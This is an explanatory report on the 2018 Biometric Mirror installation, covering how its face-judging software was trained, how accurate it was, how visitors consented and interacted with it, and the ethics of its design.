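# Biometric Mirror (2018): how Niels Wouters and Frank Vetere's face-judging installation was designed and worked

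## What Biometric Mirror was, who made it and where it was shown

Biometric Mirror was an installation that researchers at the University of Melbourne built in 2018 to get people talking about software that judges faces. Someone walking past a large screen beside a campus library saw their image on it in black and white, with an offer to find out what computers knew about them. If they raised a hand to consent, a camera took a single photograph and 14 estimates gradually appeared beside their face, starting with age and gender, then others including attractiveness, kindness, aggressiveness and "weirdness". The last screen asked them to imagine that somebody with power over them, such as an employer or the police, had received one of those estimates and acted on it.

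Software of this kind does facial analysis, which means it estimates a person's characteristics from an image of their face. Facial recognition establishes who the person is. The Biometrics Institute, a membership organisation for the field, also distinguishes confirming someone's identity from estimating their attributes. Press reports on Biometric Mirror, and the gallery that exhibited it, often used the term "facial recognition" anyway. Confusing the two matters because they go wrong in different ways. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, who was jailed for 17 months after recognition software matched him to the suspect in an assault he had not committed. That match was wrong because Gatlin was not the attacker, but there is no comparable fact against which to check a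 score for someone's weirdness.

Biometric Mirror estimated perceived traits, meaning qualities that onlookers attribute to a face whether or not the person has them. Its software learned to do this from photographs that strangers had scored. In the University of Melbourne's announcement, *Biometric Mirror highlights flaws in artificial intelligence*, project leader Niels Wouters said that the system "only calculates the estimated public perception towards facial appearance". A low value for responsibility in the on-screen list of estimates was therefore at best a forecast that strangers would think the person irresponsible. MOD., an Adelaide museum that later showed the work, told visitors that the algorithm was "accurate and correct" as a display of public perception, though not as a description of them. This overstated the algorithm's accuracy, since most of its predictions in the team's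 own tests were close to random when compared with the opinions they were supposed to reproduce.

### The makers

The project was a collaboration between the Microsoft Research Centre for Social Natural User Interfaces (SocialNUI), a University of Melbourne centre that studies how people interact with computers, and Science Gallery Melbourne, a university-linked gallery that presents science through art. Wouters worked at both. Frank Vetere, a professor in the same computing school, wrote the article that introduced the work to the public with Wouters. He is also the last of eight authors on the research paper, Wouters, Kelly and colleagues' *Biometric Mirror* (2019). The paper circulates under two subtitles, one beginning "Exploring Values and Attitudes" and the other "Exploring Ethical Opinions". The other authors are Ryan Kelly, Eduardo Velloso, Katrin Wolf, Hasan Shahid Ferdous, Joshua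 Newn and Zaher Joukhadar, the school's lead software engineer. The University of Melbourne's project page, *Biometric Mirror*, also lists a second software engineer, Jingcheng Wang, and a graduate researcher, Nick Smith.

Smith shares credit for the art version with Wouters and Lucy McRae, a science fiction artist and filmmaker who calls herself a "body architect". Neither Smith nor McRae co-wrote the paper. McRae told AnOther, in *What does beauty look like in the age of algorithms* (2018), that she joined "once the algorithm had already been invented, so to speak". According to Creative Victoria's *Magic mirror* (2018), she had met Wouters at a round-table discussion, heard his idea for a biometric mirror and wanted to collaborate because it frightened her.

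### Two versions in one year

The research version, which this report calls the library display, stood in the Eastern Resource Centre on the university's Parkville campus, next to a library, a café and a research office. Wouters and Vetere announced in The Conversation that it would open on 24 July 2018, and it ran for 50 consecutive days. If it opened on that date, its last day was 11 September.

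The art version, which this report calls the salon version, opened the next day as part of PERFECTION, the second pop-up programme of Science Gallery Melbourne, which did not yet have a permanent building. The exhibition occupied the Dulux Gallery at the Melbourne School of Design and the forecourt of a second library, the State Library of Victoria. Science Gallery Melbourne gives its dates as 12 September to 3 November. AnOther printed a closing date of 3 October, but Cosmos, in *Melbourne gallery investigates the science of perfection*, agrees with the gallery.

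Later accounts confuse the library display with the salon at PERFECTION. Science Gallery's 2020 summary, *New insights on AI and amazing public and media engagement*, reports the press coverage "during the 50 days of the exhibition", but PERFECTION spanned 53 days and the library display lasted 50. The difference matters because the interviews and session records in the 2019 paper all come from the library display, while the "perfected" face that many newspapers wrote about was a feature of the salon.

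### What the team wanted, and the four requirements

Wouters and colleagues say they aimed to explore how people understood the workings of facial analysis and what they thought about the ethics of automated decisions. Writing for the public in The Conversation, Wouters and Vetere said they wanted to "provoke challenging questions about the boundaries of AI" and to raise awareness of where unrestricted AI might lead. These aims are somewhat different, as the team used Biometric Mirror both to study visitors' views and to try to change them.

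Biometric Mirror draws on design fiction, the practice of making a convincing object from a possible future so that people can ask "what if?" and debate the answer. Wouters and colleagues wanted to go further than a story or stage performance by making something anyone could walk up to and use, so that people would think about the consequences for themselves.

They set four design requirements. One, *realistic materiality*, meant that the installation should look and behave like something a shop or a security firm might already have installed. The team wanted reactions to a plausible system, so they preferred working software on a real public screen to the common "Wizard of Oz" prototype, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software.

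For *natural interaction and environment*, the team took the study out of the laboratory. People encounter surveillance cameras without arranging to, so the team wanted them to come across the screen by chance, in the sort of place where such a system might operate. They also hoped that users, bystanders and onlookers would discuss it with each other, which couldn't happen in an interview room.

Under the heading *embody concerns*, the team deliberately gave the installation two faults that critics find in commercial facial analysis. It did not explain how it arrived at its estimates, and visitors could not contest them. This way, people would experience the problem themselves instead of reading about it.

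The remaining requirement was *well-being*. The demonstration worked by involving people personally, through their own faces and scores, and the team wanted it to have as much impact as possible without doing harm. So they undertook to protect users before, during and after a session and to let them decide whether to continue.

This last requirement is hard to reconcile with the others. An installation that justified its estimates and accepted corrections would be kinder to the visitor, but it would no longer resemble the systems that the team was criticising. Informed consent is also difficult, because people react less naturally the more they know beforehand. In *The man inside the mirror*, Wouters told the chemicals company BASF that "we wanted to push the ethics as much as we could", and the paper shows that the team worried about how far they could go.

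The team responded by leaving the estimates unexplained on the screen and providing explanations separately. Every screen showed the address of a project website, a printed sheet next to the display gave contact details for the university's counselling service, and visitors could end the session at any point by walking away. A two-week pilot among research staff, which offered only a brief plain-language statement, had shown the need for some of this. Two researchers raised concerns about the ethics of the study, and the team learned from talking to them that the problem was the lack of a public source explaining what the study was for, how it worked or what the data meant.

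In their risk assessment, the team recognised that a wrong estimate could hurt people, especially those whom others had misjudged before, and that the public could take the project as an endorsement of the norms it set out to question. Wouters and colleagues obtained approval from the university's ethics committee and planned an explanatory article in two media outlets for launch day. University press staff also had "holding statements" ready in case of criticism. These explanations could only help people who read them, so a passer-by who walked off after an unflattering score without looking at the sheet or the website would have had little protection beyond the freedom to leave.

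### The salon and the Marquardt mask

McRae told AnOther that the scientists' technology had "a very clunky, unsexy interface", and she proposed turning it into a digital beauty salon. She may have meant the interface of the library display, which the team had deliberately kept plain, using bare white and blue text to suggest raw data. McRae wanted something "feminine and imperfect" that looked like no previous algorithm. Unlike people who pass a surveillance camera, people who book a beauty treatment choose to be there, and they half expect to hear what is wrong with their face.

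A visitor to PERFECTION stepped behind a curtain into a perspex booth and looked at a screen while a camera analysed their face. Creative Victoria describes a readout of age, gender and traits such as introversion, kindness and responsibility. The software then morphed the visitor's image into a mathematically "perfect" version. A writer for AnOther called this a "digital facial".

The standard of perfection was the Marquardt mask, a template of facial proportions devised by Stephen Marquardt, a Californian surgeon. It is based on the golden ratio, φ = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. A line is divided in this ratio when the whole is to the longer part as the longer part is to the shorter. In a regular decagon, the distance from the centre to a corner is φ times the length of a side. Marquardt Beauty Analysis' *Making The Mask* describes how Marquardt starts with one large decagon figure, crossed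 by lines radiating from its corners, which frames the face. He then places 42 smaller copies inside it, each scaled down by multiples of φ. Every copy has to share at least two lines or crossing points with the large figure. He keeps the segments that trace the eyes, nose, lips and outline of the face, and discards the rest.

His company, Marquardt Beauty Analysis, claims in *Beauty's mystique and power is undeniable* that the mask identifies characteristics "universally perceived as beautiful" in every era, culture and race. *Making The Mask* goes further and describes the same geometry as the "source code" of DNA.

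The evidence that the mask applies universally is poor. *Art or Science?* (2018), a review of research on facial beauty, lists a 2007 study that used the mask to rate photographs taken before and after surgery. The results were not statistically significant, though the study still concluded that the mask was useful. The review also lists a 2008 analysis that judged the mask "not ideal". Critics object that it fits sub-Saharan African and East Asian faces badly, and that it best matches the rather masculine features of white fashion models, which most people do not prefer even in white women. *Proportions of the aesthetic African-Caribbean face* found that facial ratios in a black population did not agree with the golden ratio. That study did not test the mask itself, so it weakens the premise but does not disprove it. McRae complained to AnOther that surgeons everywhere use a mask "based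 on a white male". She seems to have the sex wrong, but the critics share her objection about race.

The salon used the mask to discredit it. "Everybody has a tucked-in chin, pinched nose", McRae told Creative Victoria, and in proto.life's *This Artist Shows Why Science is Too Important* she said that in a world bent on perfection "we're all going to look the same". The demonstration is effective, though it is less about AI than the publicity suggested. Any procedure that pulls every face towards one template will make the faces look alike, and Marquardt drew this template from geometry, without machine learning. Both the readout and the morph present somebody's judgement as if it were a measurement.

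At the salon, Biometric Mirror rated a reporter for the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, as 44 per cent weird and 18 per cent kind, and the mask reshaped the reporter's face into a triangle. The University of Melbourne lists the original report, *I went in search of the perfect face – and discovered the limits of AI*, under 1 October 2018. O'Neill (2019), in *I let an algorithm in a mirror show me a 'perfect' version*, reported scores of 100 per cent for weirdness, 40 for kindness and 0 for aggressiveness at the 2019 Dublin showing.

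No published account specifies whether the salon ran the same model as the library display. Creative Victoria states that the data for the salon's analysis came from the SocialNUI team, and McRae remembered an algorithm that existed before she arrived, so the two very likely had a common origin. But the library display rated each trait as low, average or high, with a separate percentage for the model's confidence in that rating, while the reporters give only one percentage per trait. Perhaps the salon scored people differently, or perhaps the reporters mistook the confidence figure for the strength of the trait. In that case, the figure in "44 per cent weird" was the model's confidence in its rating for weirdness.

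### Later showings

Biometric Mirror travelled for several years, mostly in versions based on the salon. Science Gallery Dublin showed it from June to October 2019, with a "surgeon" who booked visitors in, and the team demonstrated it at meetings of the World Economic Forum and the World Bank. In August 2020 the Nxt Museum in Amsterdam opened a new version, which Nxt Museum's *Biometric Mirror* describes as a "spongy, temple of tech". According to the University of Melbourne's *Biometric Mirror's new technology temple in the Netherlands*, visitors sat or stood at padded shrines and, as a precaution against Covid, used their own phones and head movements as controls. Afterwards they were emailed a report with their full readout and their "perfect" face. This version also estimated trustworthiness and intelligence, which the library display had not. MOD., which belongs to the University of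 South Australia, showed the work in its 2022 exhibition INVISIBILITY and told visitors that over 33,000 people had judged the faces behind the algorithm. The 2019 paper reports that 1,274 people rated about 26 photographs each, or some 33,400 ratings in total, so the museum probably mistook the number of ratings for the number of people. The University of South Australia (2022) scheduled the exhibition to run until late November 2022. It is the most recent showing with a documented date, and there is no record of one in 2025 or 2026.

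## How the estimates were produced from a photograph

The software behind the library display learned from photographs that other researchers had collected and asked strangers to score. Wouters and colleagues turned those scores into labels, trained a model to assign the labels to new faces, and applied it to the one picture the camera took of each visitor.

### The photographs

The photographs came from the 10k US Adult Faces Database, which Wilma Bainbridge, Phillip Isola and Aude Oliva built for a 2013 study of which faces people remember. They generated random names from US census data and collected faces that Google Image Search returned for those names. The database contains 10,168 photographs and psychological measures for 2,222 of them, according to Bainbridge's *10k US Adult Faces Database*.

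The researchers searched by name to get natural photographs instead of posed laboratory portraits, but they did not ask the people pictured for consent. This is awkward for an exhibit about consent, because Biometric Mirror waited for visitors to raise a hand before photographing them, then judged them with a model trained on people who had no such choice. Wouters and colleagues discuss the visitors' consent at length but do not mention this problem. Bainbridge protects the download with a password and a licence so that the data are used "solely for research purposes", which limits misuse but does not replace the consent of the people pictured.

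The database sorts its faces into five races. Wouters and colleagues give only the percentages, so the counts below are calculated from those percentages and the total of 2,222 scored faces.

| Race label in the database | Share of photographs | Approximate number of faces |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 82.67% | 1,837 |
| African | 9.95% | 221 |
| Hispanic | 3.24% | 72 |
| Asian | 3.06% | 68 |
| Middle Eastern | 1.08% | 24 |

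These whole numbers reproduce every published percentage to two decimal places, so the percentages very probably describe the 2,222 faces and not the full collection.

Twenty-four faces are very few to learn from. Microsoft's *Quickstart* for Custom Vision, the service the team used, calls for at least 30 images per label. Microsoft's *How to improve your Custom Vision model* recommends 50, and advises that the most common label should have no more than twice as many images as the rarest. The team's ratio was about 77 to 1. These guidelines are current, but the recommendation of 50 already existed in August 2018, when La Vigne (2018), in *Exploring the Custom Vision Service*, added that 15 or 20 could be enough for a fairly accurate model. That may be true for his example, broken and unbroken toy train tracks, but it is a lot to expect for race.

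The team knew they were applying American categories to mostly non-American visitors. They kept the database's labels, including its two genders, to show the harm such labels do. Aboriginal visitors, for example, had no correct category.

### The ratings

Bainbridge and her co-authors had 1,274 online workers score the 2,222 faces on 20 traits and their opposites. Their 2013 study gives the scale as 1 to 9, but Wouters and colleagues give it as 1 to 10.

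Workers rated an average of 26.24 photographs each, giving roughly 33,400 ratings in total, or 15 per face. *Predicting Social Perception from Faces* (2019), a separate study of the same database, also reports 15 raters per face. New Atlas' *Biometric Mirror starkly demonstrates how facial recognition systems amplify human bias* refers to "over 30,000 respondents", about 26 times the actual number. New Atlas probably mistook ratings for people, as MOD. later did.

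The work was also very unevenly divided. The standard deviation of the workers' totals was 68.04 photographs, more than two and a half times the average, so the busiest worker must have rated more than 200 faces. The exhibit's measure of "public perception" therefore depended heavily on the tastes of a few prolific raters.

### From ratings to labels

Custom Vision learns to assign labels to images, so the team needed labels rather than scores. They reduced the scale to three values, "low", "average" and "high", because some attributes had too few images for a finer division.

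Converting the scores to labels discarded information. If "high" began at 6 (an invented figure), faces scoring 5.9 and 6.1 would get different labels, while faces scoring 4.1 and 5.9 might share one. The model would have to find a visible difference between the first two faces, which the raters had scored almost the same. Averages of 15 opinions also tend to fall near the middle of a scale, so dividing the scale into equal ranges would probably have left most faces labelled "average". Wouters and colleagues do not report where they divided the scale or how many faces received each label.

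*Predicting Social Perception from Faces* used the same photographs differently, splitting the scores for warmth and competence into two classes each. It lists only about 240 images per class. This leaves roughly a fifth of the scored faces for each trait, but the model needs no third category for middling scores.

### Training on a commercial service

The team built the model with two Microsoft products. Azure Face offered ready-made estimates, including age, gender and emotion, while Custom Vision let customers train a model on their own labels. The paper does not specify which product supplied which line of the readout. Azure Face probably supplied the ages in years, since a three-label scheme can't have produced them. The perceived traits must have come from Custom Vision.

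Training an image model from scratch takes a huge number of examples. Custom Vision needs few because it uses transfer learning, as Microsoft's *Comparing Image-Classification Systems* (2017) explains. The method starts with a network already trained to classify a very large collection of everyday images. Its earlier layers respond to lines, shapes and regions, which are useful for almost any picture, and only the last few layers classify the picture. The developer keeps the earlier layers fixed, replaces the last ones, and trains the replacements on the new images.

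cloud4scieng's *Cloud Services for Transfer Learning on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) illustrates this with Inception-V3, a network from Google. By the time an image reaches the final stage, the network has reduced it to about 2,000 numbers. The new final stage multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to give a score for every label, and converts the scores into probabilities. For three labels that means learning about 6,000 weights, where the full network has tens of millions. Custom Vision itself is a black box, so its details may differ. In cloud4scieng's trial it learned to tell four types of galaxy apart from 19 images of each, and got 75 per cent of the test images right.

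Unlike a galaxy's type, a trait like responsibility is not visible in an image, and no expert can check it. Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?* warns that the service is designed for major differences between images and is not optimal for subtle ones, such as small cracks or dents. The difference between a face of average responsibility and one of high responsibility is presumably even subtler.

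### The 14 estimates

The finished system estimated age, gender, race, emotion, kindness, happiness, commonness, responsibility, attractiveness, sociability, introversion, aggressiveness, weirdness and emotional stability. The team chose the last 11 to provoke a reaction and make visitors suspicious of the psychology behind them. They changed the database's "emotional instability" to "emotional stability", which they thought was less likely to hurt.

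Sociability and introversion appear as separate lines, although they are opposites in the database. The published design did not prevent a visitor from scoring high on both. Somebody who noticed this contradiction would have had good reason to doubt the readout, but the paper does not mention whether anyone did.

A confidence value appeared beside each estimate and also determined the imagined scenario at the end of the session. These values are easy to misread because the service can score each label separately, so the scores need not add up to 100 per cent. When La Vigne tested his toy railway model on an unbroken track, it gave a probability of 79.2 per cent for "normal" and 60.2 per cent for "broken". If the team set up their model the same way, a visitor whom it rated highly aggressive with 80 per cent confidence might also have had a substantial score for low aggressiveness, which the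 screen did not show.

### How close to random the estimates were

The team checked the model by k-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the photographs into k groups, training on all but one, testing on the group left out, and repeating until every group has been used for testing. In *Model selection metric in Custom Vision*, a question on Microsoft's user forum, GGG9 notes that Custom Vision uses this method to calculate the performance figures it displays, so the team may have copied theirs from the screen.

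The model assigned 53.3 per cent of the labels it should have (its recall), and 58.7 per cent of the labels it did assign agreed with the raters (its precision). Wouters and colleagues describe most predictions as "close to random".

The phrase would fit a choice between two labels, where guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. Guessing evenly among three labels would be right about 33 per cent of the time, and the model did much better than that.

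But random guessing is a low bar, because a model can often beat it by always giving the most common answer. For race, always answering "Caucasian" would be right for 82.67 per cent of the database. For a perceived trait, if 60 per cent of faces were "average" and 20 per cent each were "low" and "high" (these figures are invented), always answering "average" would be right 60 per cent of the time, slightly better than the team's model on both measures. If the three labels were equally common, this method would be right only 33 per cent of the time, and the team's model would have learned something from the photographs.

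Recall also depends on the method of averaging. In the invented example, always answering "average" finds all of the average faces and none of the others, so the mean recall across the three labels is 33 per cent. "Close to random" may be right, but the published figures can't confirm it, because the paper doesn't report the class balance, the results for individual traits or the method of averaging.

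Microsoft counts a prediction only when its probability passes a threshold, which is 50 per cent by default. If the team kept this setting, pooled all the labels and allowed each face at most one label per trait, the two scores imply that the model labelled about 91 of every 100 faces (53.3 ÷ 58.7). It would have labelled 53 correctly and 38 wrongly, and left nine unlabelled.

About four in ten labels did not match the raters' judgments. If that rate held for every trait, a visitor could expect around four errors in the ten lines from kindness to emotional stability, excluding emotion. The error rate in the library was probably higher, because cross-validation tested the model on photographs from the same collection it had learned from, while the display photographed Australian library visitors with its own camera in its own lighting.

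### One reporter, two readouts

The New Atlas reporter tried the library display twice. The first time, the reporter wore glasses, and the display gave an age of 50 and ratings of highly aggressive (with 100 per cent confidence), highly weird, rather unhappy and irresponsible. Without the glasses, the estimated age fell by 18 years and the estimated ethnicity changed. Ratings for kindness and emotional stability rose, which the reporter put down to smiling more, while those for aggressiveness and weirdness stayed high.

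The reporter's age and ethnicity had not changed between photographs, so at least one readout was badly wrong about age and at least one about ethnicity. Two informal runs can't establish an error rate, and they don't show why the readouts differed, because both the glasses and the smile changed.

Microsoft's guidance gives an example of how this can happen. A model trained on pictures of apples in hands and citrus fruit on white plates may learn to distinguish hands from plates instead of apples from citrus. Glasses could have a similar effect if they were more common among the older faces in the training photographs. The stable result for aggressiveness is no more reassuring, because a model can repeat a mistake and the 100 per cent measures only the model's confidence.

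Niels Wouters told New Atlas that the system tended to rate men with beards as highly aggressive. He gave this as an example of human bias in the data, and it may well be one. It could also be a shortcut like the hands and plates, with the model giving beards more weight than the raters did. Distinguishing them would require comparing the raters' scores for bearded men with the model's, and the team has not published that comparison.

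### Whether only the data were at fault

"The algorithm is accurate, the algorithm works flawlessly", Wouters told New Atlas, but he called the dataset "just wrong" because it was subjective. Computerworld also quotes him making this distinction.

Wouters is right that subjective scores can't reveal what a person is like. As he told New Atlas, he might look emotionally unstable on a Sunday morning without being so. But the model was meant to predict the raters' opinions, however prejudiced, and it got many of them wrong. "Flawlessly" is defensible only in the sense that the program ran as its makers intended.

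The model was too unreliable to show how strangers would see the person in front of the screen. This matters because someone who hears that the algorithm accurately predicts public perception can conclude that strangers find them weird, even if they dismiss "highly weird" as a verdict on their character.

Lindsey Zuloaga of HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, made the opposing argument to New Atlas. She said that software makes bias measurable, whereas nobody can inspect what a human interviewer is thinking. A company can run a model on thousands of faces and compare the results by group, but finding no difference between groups does not show that the scores measure anything about the applicants.

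### Better predictions of the same prejudice

Other researchers have predicted first impressions much more successfully. A year before Biometric Mirror, *Learning to see people like people* (2017) adapted existing neural networks to predict ratings for 20 pairs of social traits. In all 40 dimensions, the model's predictions correlated with the average human rating better than the humans' ratings correlated with each other. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because averaging removes the quirks of individual raters and leaves an easier target. Still, the result suggests that better scores than the exhibit's poor ones were possible.

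Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, collected 1,020,000 judgments of about 1,000 realistic synthetic faces, covering 34 attributes with at least 30 raters for each. They described every face by 512 numbers taken from a network that generates faces, z₁ to z₅₁₂, and predicted its average rating y with a weighted sum:

y = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

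Fitting the model means finding the weights w that best reproduce the ratings. For every attribute except "typical", "familiar" and "gay", the model accounted for from just over half to almost four-fifths of the variation in ratings of faces it had not seen.

Peterson and colleagues had a million judgments across 34 attributes, or about 30,000 per attribute. The older database used for Biometric Mirror has roughly 33,000 per trait, so a shortage of ratings does not obviously explain the exhibit's weaker performance. Peterson and colleagues had twice as many raters per face, and found that accuracy rose considerably for most attributes as they went from five raters to 30. They also predicted the full range of scores instead of dividing it into three, and started from a network specialised in faces. Any of these differences could have helped, as could the use of synthetic images, but their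 measure of success is not directly comparable with precision and recall.

None of this makes the predictions truer of the people in the photographs. Peterson and colleagues call subjective inferences from faces "generally inaccurate", even though people around the world tend to agree on them and they can affect elections and criminal sentences. In the notes to the *One Million Impressions (OMI) dataset*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues warn that the ratings reflect stereotypes the raters share. A model can learn an impression because raters agree on it, but people can agree on a stereotype, so a Biometric Mirror that predicted ratings more accurately would have reproduced its raters' prejudices more closely.

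Software can now produce such estimates without a purpose-built set of ratings. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested five vision-language models, general systems that answer written questions about images, with yes-or-no questions about the personality of people in photographs. The models tended to attribute negative traits to people with darker skin and positive traits to people with lighter skin. They were also more likely to attribute negative traits to men than to women.

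### What Microsoft has withdrawn

Nobody could now build Biometric Mirror in quite the same way. On 21 June 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that Azure Face would stop offering new customers estimates of emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft said that experts do not agree on what emotions are, that the link between expression and feeling does not hold across regions and groups of people, and that such estimates could expose people to stereotyping or unfair denial of services. It made an exception for accessibility, and Fortune (2022) reported that the technology would remain in Seeing AI, an app that describes objects for people with visual impairments.

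Microsoft has withdrawn less than its announcement suggested. Its *Face detection, attributes, and input data* now lists only emotion and gender as retired. Age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup are "limited", and customers can ask for them if Microsoft considers their use responsible. Azure Face still reports whether the person is wearing glasses, along with technical details such as blur, exposure and head angle.

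Those restrictions apply to Azure Face's ready-made estimates, but the perceived traits came from labels that the team supplied to Custom Vision. Microsoft is retiring Custom Vision entirely and will fully support existing customers until 25 September 2028. It recommends other tools for training custom image models, as well as generative AI.

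## What the visitor did and saw, and the imagined decision at the end

At the library display, the team spread each visitor's 14 estimates over a session that began with a live picture of the visitor and ended with an invented decision. The visitor had to agree to continue at three points.

### From the opening screen to the readout

The opening screen had bold lettering and a bright colour gradient over a live, mirrored view of the space in black and white. Passers-by who saw themselves moving in it could tell the screen was interactive, but little else. Wouters described the system as "quite secretive about what to expect" at first in Digital Trends' *Judgmental A.I. mirror rates how trustworthy you are based on your looks*.

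Curious visitors agreed to take part by raising a hand. A Microsoft Kinect, a depth sensor that tracks body position, detected the gesture, so visitors didn't have to touch the screen or take out a phone. The picture then narrowed from the whole space to the person who had raised a hand.

The opening screen showed people who never raised a hand, and the Kinect counted bystanders during sessions, both without asking permission. Wouters and colleagues did no other analysis of these people because they had not necessarily consented. Raising a hand therefore served as permission for face analysis.

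The installation then showed a short briefing about the growing popularity of facial analysis, which encouraged the visitor to come closer. It asked for consent again, this time to take a photo, analyse it and display the results. When the visitor agreed, the camera took one picture and a unique session number appeared. Age and gender appeared three seconds apart.

The display then paused for the third request. If the visitor agreed again, the other 12 lines appeared at the same pace, over about 36 seconds. They covered ethnicity and the 11 attributes the team had picked to provoke a reaction.

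Asking for consent three times is better than asking once, because visitors knew a little more each time. By the third request they had seen estimates of their age and gender. But these are mild compared with what followed, and somebody who has just read a plausible age has little reason to expect a rating for weirdness. The team kept the briefing ambiguous to resemble a real surveillance system, but hoped to give people a general idea of what was coming. Listing the 12 remaining attributes before the third request would have made the consent better informed, but would have removed much of the surprise.

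### Why it looked like a terminal

After the opening screen, the bright colours disappeared and the rest of the session imitated a Unix terminal, the text-only window in which programmers type commands and read the results. The left half of the screen showed a live picture of the visitor's face, and the right half showed messages, requests for consent and a readout with columns for the attribute, its value and the confidence value.

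Wouters and colleagues give two reasons for this. Modern applications hide their data behind a polished surface, and the team wanted visitors to see the layer that usually only developers see and understand. They also thought bare figures were the most ethical way to present the results, because the format showed that the system had not interpreted them further.

The second reason is weaker, because a plain format hides the steps behind a result just as much as a polished one does. Before the screen showed a low value for responsibility, strangers had scored photographs, the team had reduced their scores to three labels, and the model had estimated which label fitted the visitor.

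The live picture could also mislead visitors, because the model analysed only a single photograph. If a visitor smiled halfway through, the face on the left changed but the figures on the right did not. One interviewee guessed that the system worked from small movements of the face.

### Two ways to stop

Visitors could end the session at any point by covering their eyes with their hands or by walking away. The team wanted a withdrawal gesture that the software would not confuse with a raised hand, since a mix-up could record a refusal as consent. They tested the recognition software in the laboratory and kept refining it during the pilot and the public run. They let people end the session by walking away because the model was likely to get some visitors' gender or race wrong, and a hurt person would probably walk off anyway.

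Both ways of ending the session led to a debrief screen that encouraged public debate about the technology, followed by instructions for removing the session data. Visitors presumably needed their session number to do this. Anyone who ended the session by walking away would have had their back to the screen and may have missed the instructions.

Wouters and colleagues write that the system erased all information when a visitor walked away, yet their logs recorded at what point people abandoned their sessions. The system may have deleted the photograph and estimates but kept a bare record of the session, though the paper does not explain this.

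A bystander once put her hand in front of the face of the person using the display, and the software treated this as the user's own withdrawal. Losing the session did no harm, but the team realised that a bystander could just as easily raise a hand and consent for somebody else, who would then see estimates they had not agreed to see. They call this "interaction hijacking".

The problem was foreseeable, since the team hoped people would discuss the display with each other. About two-thirds of sessions involved more than one person. The Kinect was already tracking bystanders' bodies, so the software might have been able to check who had raised an arm, but the paper does not mention such a check.

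### How the software chose a scenario

The speculative scenario came after the last estimate. The team had written 12 texts, and the software chose one by finding the psychometric attribute with the highest confidence value. It selected this attribute regardless of whether the attribute's value was low, average or high.

The paper gives three examples of what visitors had to imagine. If the system perceived a visitor as aggressive, the police would receive all their data and monitor their every movement. If it rated them as highly introverted, recruitment agencies would exclude them from all management positions. If it rated them as highly weird, health professionals would offer them counselling.

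Computerworld printed another scenario, addressed to someone who looked 34 and attractive but also "very emotionally unstable". It continued, "Imagine that I send this to your employer", and the employer then rules the person out for management. This wording undid the precaution of renaming "emotional instability" in the readout. Computerworld may have printed an early draft, or the team may have changed the readout and forgotten to update the scenario.

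The paper does not print all 12 texts. One may have involved insurance, because Wouters asked New Atlas why an insurer who considered somebody irresponsible wouldn't raise that person's fees.

To see how the rule works, suppose a visitor gets the following readout, in which all the figures are invented.

| Attribute | Value | Confidence value |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness | average | 57% |
| Responsibility | low | 62% |
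| Introversion | high | 74% |
| Aggressiveness | high | 81% |
| Weirdness | high | 48% |

The largest confidence value is 81 per cent, for aggressiveness, so the visitor has to imagine the police monitoring her. If her friends would call her shy and gentle, the system is right about her introversion, but the imagined scenario is based on its wrong estimate of her aggressiveness.

If she took off her glasses and tried again, the second readout might be identical except that the confidence value for aggressiveness had fallen by 11 points, to 70 per cent. The system would still rate her as highly aggressive, but introversion would now have the highest confidence value, so the imagined recruiters would exclude her from management and the police would lose interest in her.

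An estimate with a high confidence value can still be wrong, and choosing the largest value makes this problem worse. If the values are partly error, the largest of a dozen is more likely than the others to have been inflated by it. The display rated the New Atlas reporter as highly aggressive with 100 per cent confidence, but the reporter called that trait "undeniably at odds with my own personality". Under the rule, the reporter should have received the police scenario, unless another attribute also reached 100 per cent. The reporter does not mention which scenario appeared.

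The rule is an unrealistic model of how organisations make decisions. An employer would normally judge every applicant on the same qualities, and would have no reason to ignore someone's introversion because the software reported higher confidence in its rating of their weirdness. The rule was useful because it gave each visitor a consequence based on their own readout and showed how a mistake reported with high confidence can lead to a decision, which could also happen under a more sensible rule.

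Part of how this worked is unknown. Covering 11 attributes at three levels each would have taken 33 texts, and there were only 12. That matches the number of lines that appeared after the third request, so each line may have had its own text, including the one for ethnicity. But the published examples all describe someone who stands out. If most faces in the training data were labelled "average", the model's highest confidence would often have been for an average value, and the police would have no obvious use for knowing that someone's aggressiveness was average. The team may have excluded average values from the selection or written texts loose enough to fit them.

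### Protections and their limits

The scenarios used the words "imagine that" so visitors would not think anyone had really sent their data to the police or an employer. This was a sensible precaution because the team had worked hard to make everything else look real.

In the pilot, research staff came across the display by chance, and nobody from the team stood beside it. Two of them were troubled by missing information, which the project page for the public run supplied. The page had answers to common questions, an explanation of each attribute, and contact details for counselling services and the responsible researcher.

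Only research staff could take part in the pilot, so it was a poor guide to how the public would cope. Researchers know what ethics approval is and where to complain, but a first-year student who felt insulted by the readout might not have realised they could complain.

The launch-day article could help visitors understand what the display was for. The holding statements, which press staff never had to issue, were mainly meant to protect the university and the project.

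Most visitors had only written information to rely on, because the three researchers spent a total of 51 hours in the space, which was open for 650 hours (13 hours a day for 50 days). Wouters and colleagues acknowledge that they could not follow up with every visitor to find out who felt harmed. They also ask what happens to people who start to struggle with their results later, or whose friends put pressure on them after seeing the screen.

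### Whether to keep the gender and race labels

There is a good argument for the team's choice to keep gender and race in the readout, since showing the database's crude labels exposes their harm. Visitors can't easily prove that they are responsible people, but they know their own race and can spot a mistake about it. According to Wouters and colleagues, people most often lost faith in the system when it clearly got their race wrong. Without the race label, more visitors might have believed the rest of the readout.

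The burden fell on the people whom the system misjudged, while visitors with the right label saw nothing wrong. Digital Trends gives two examples of possible mistakes, an Asian student labelled as Hispanic and an Indigenous Australian labelled as African. The model could have got the first right, since "Asian" was one of its labels, but it had no correct label for the second. Both would look like ordinary errors on the screen. Showing the five possible labels beside the estimate would have revealed the problem to everyone, including visitors whom the system labelled correctly.

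The team also displayed the word "ethnicity" rather than "race" because they considered it less volatile. This may have softened the wording slightly, but the categories stayed the same.

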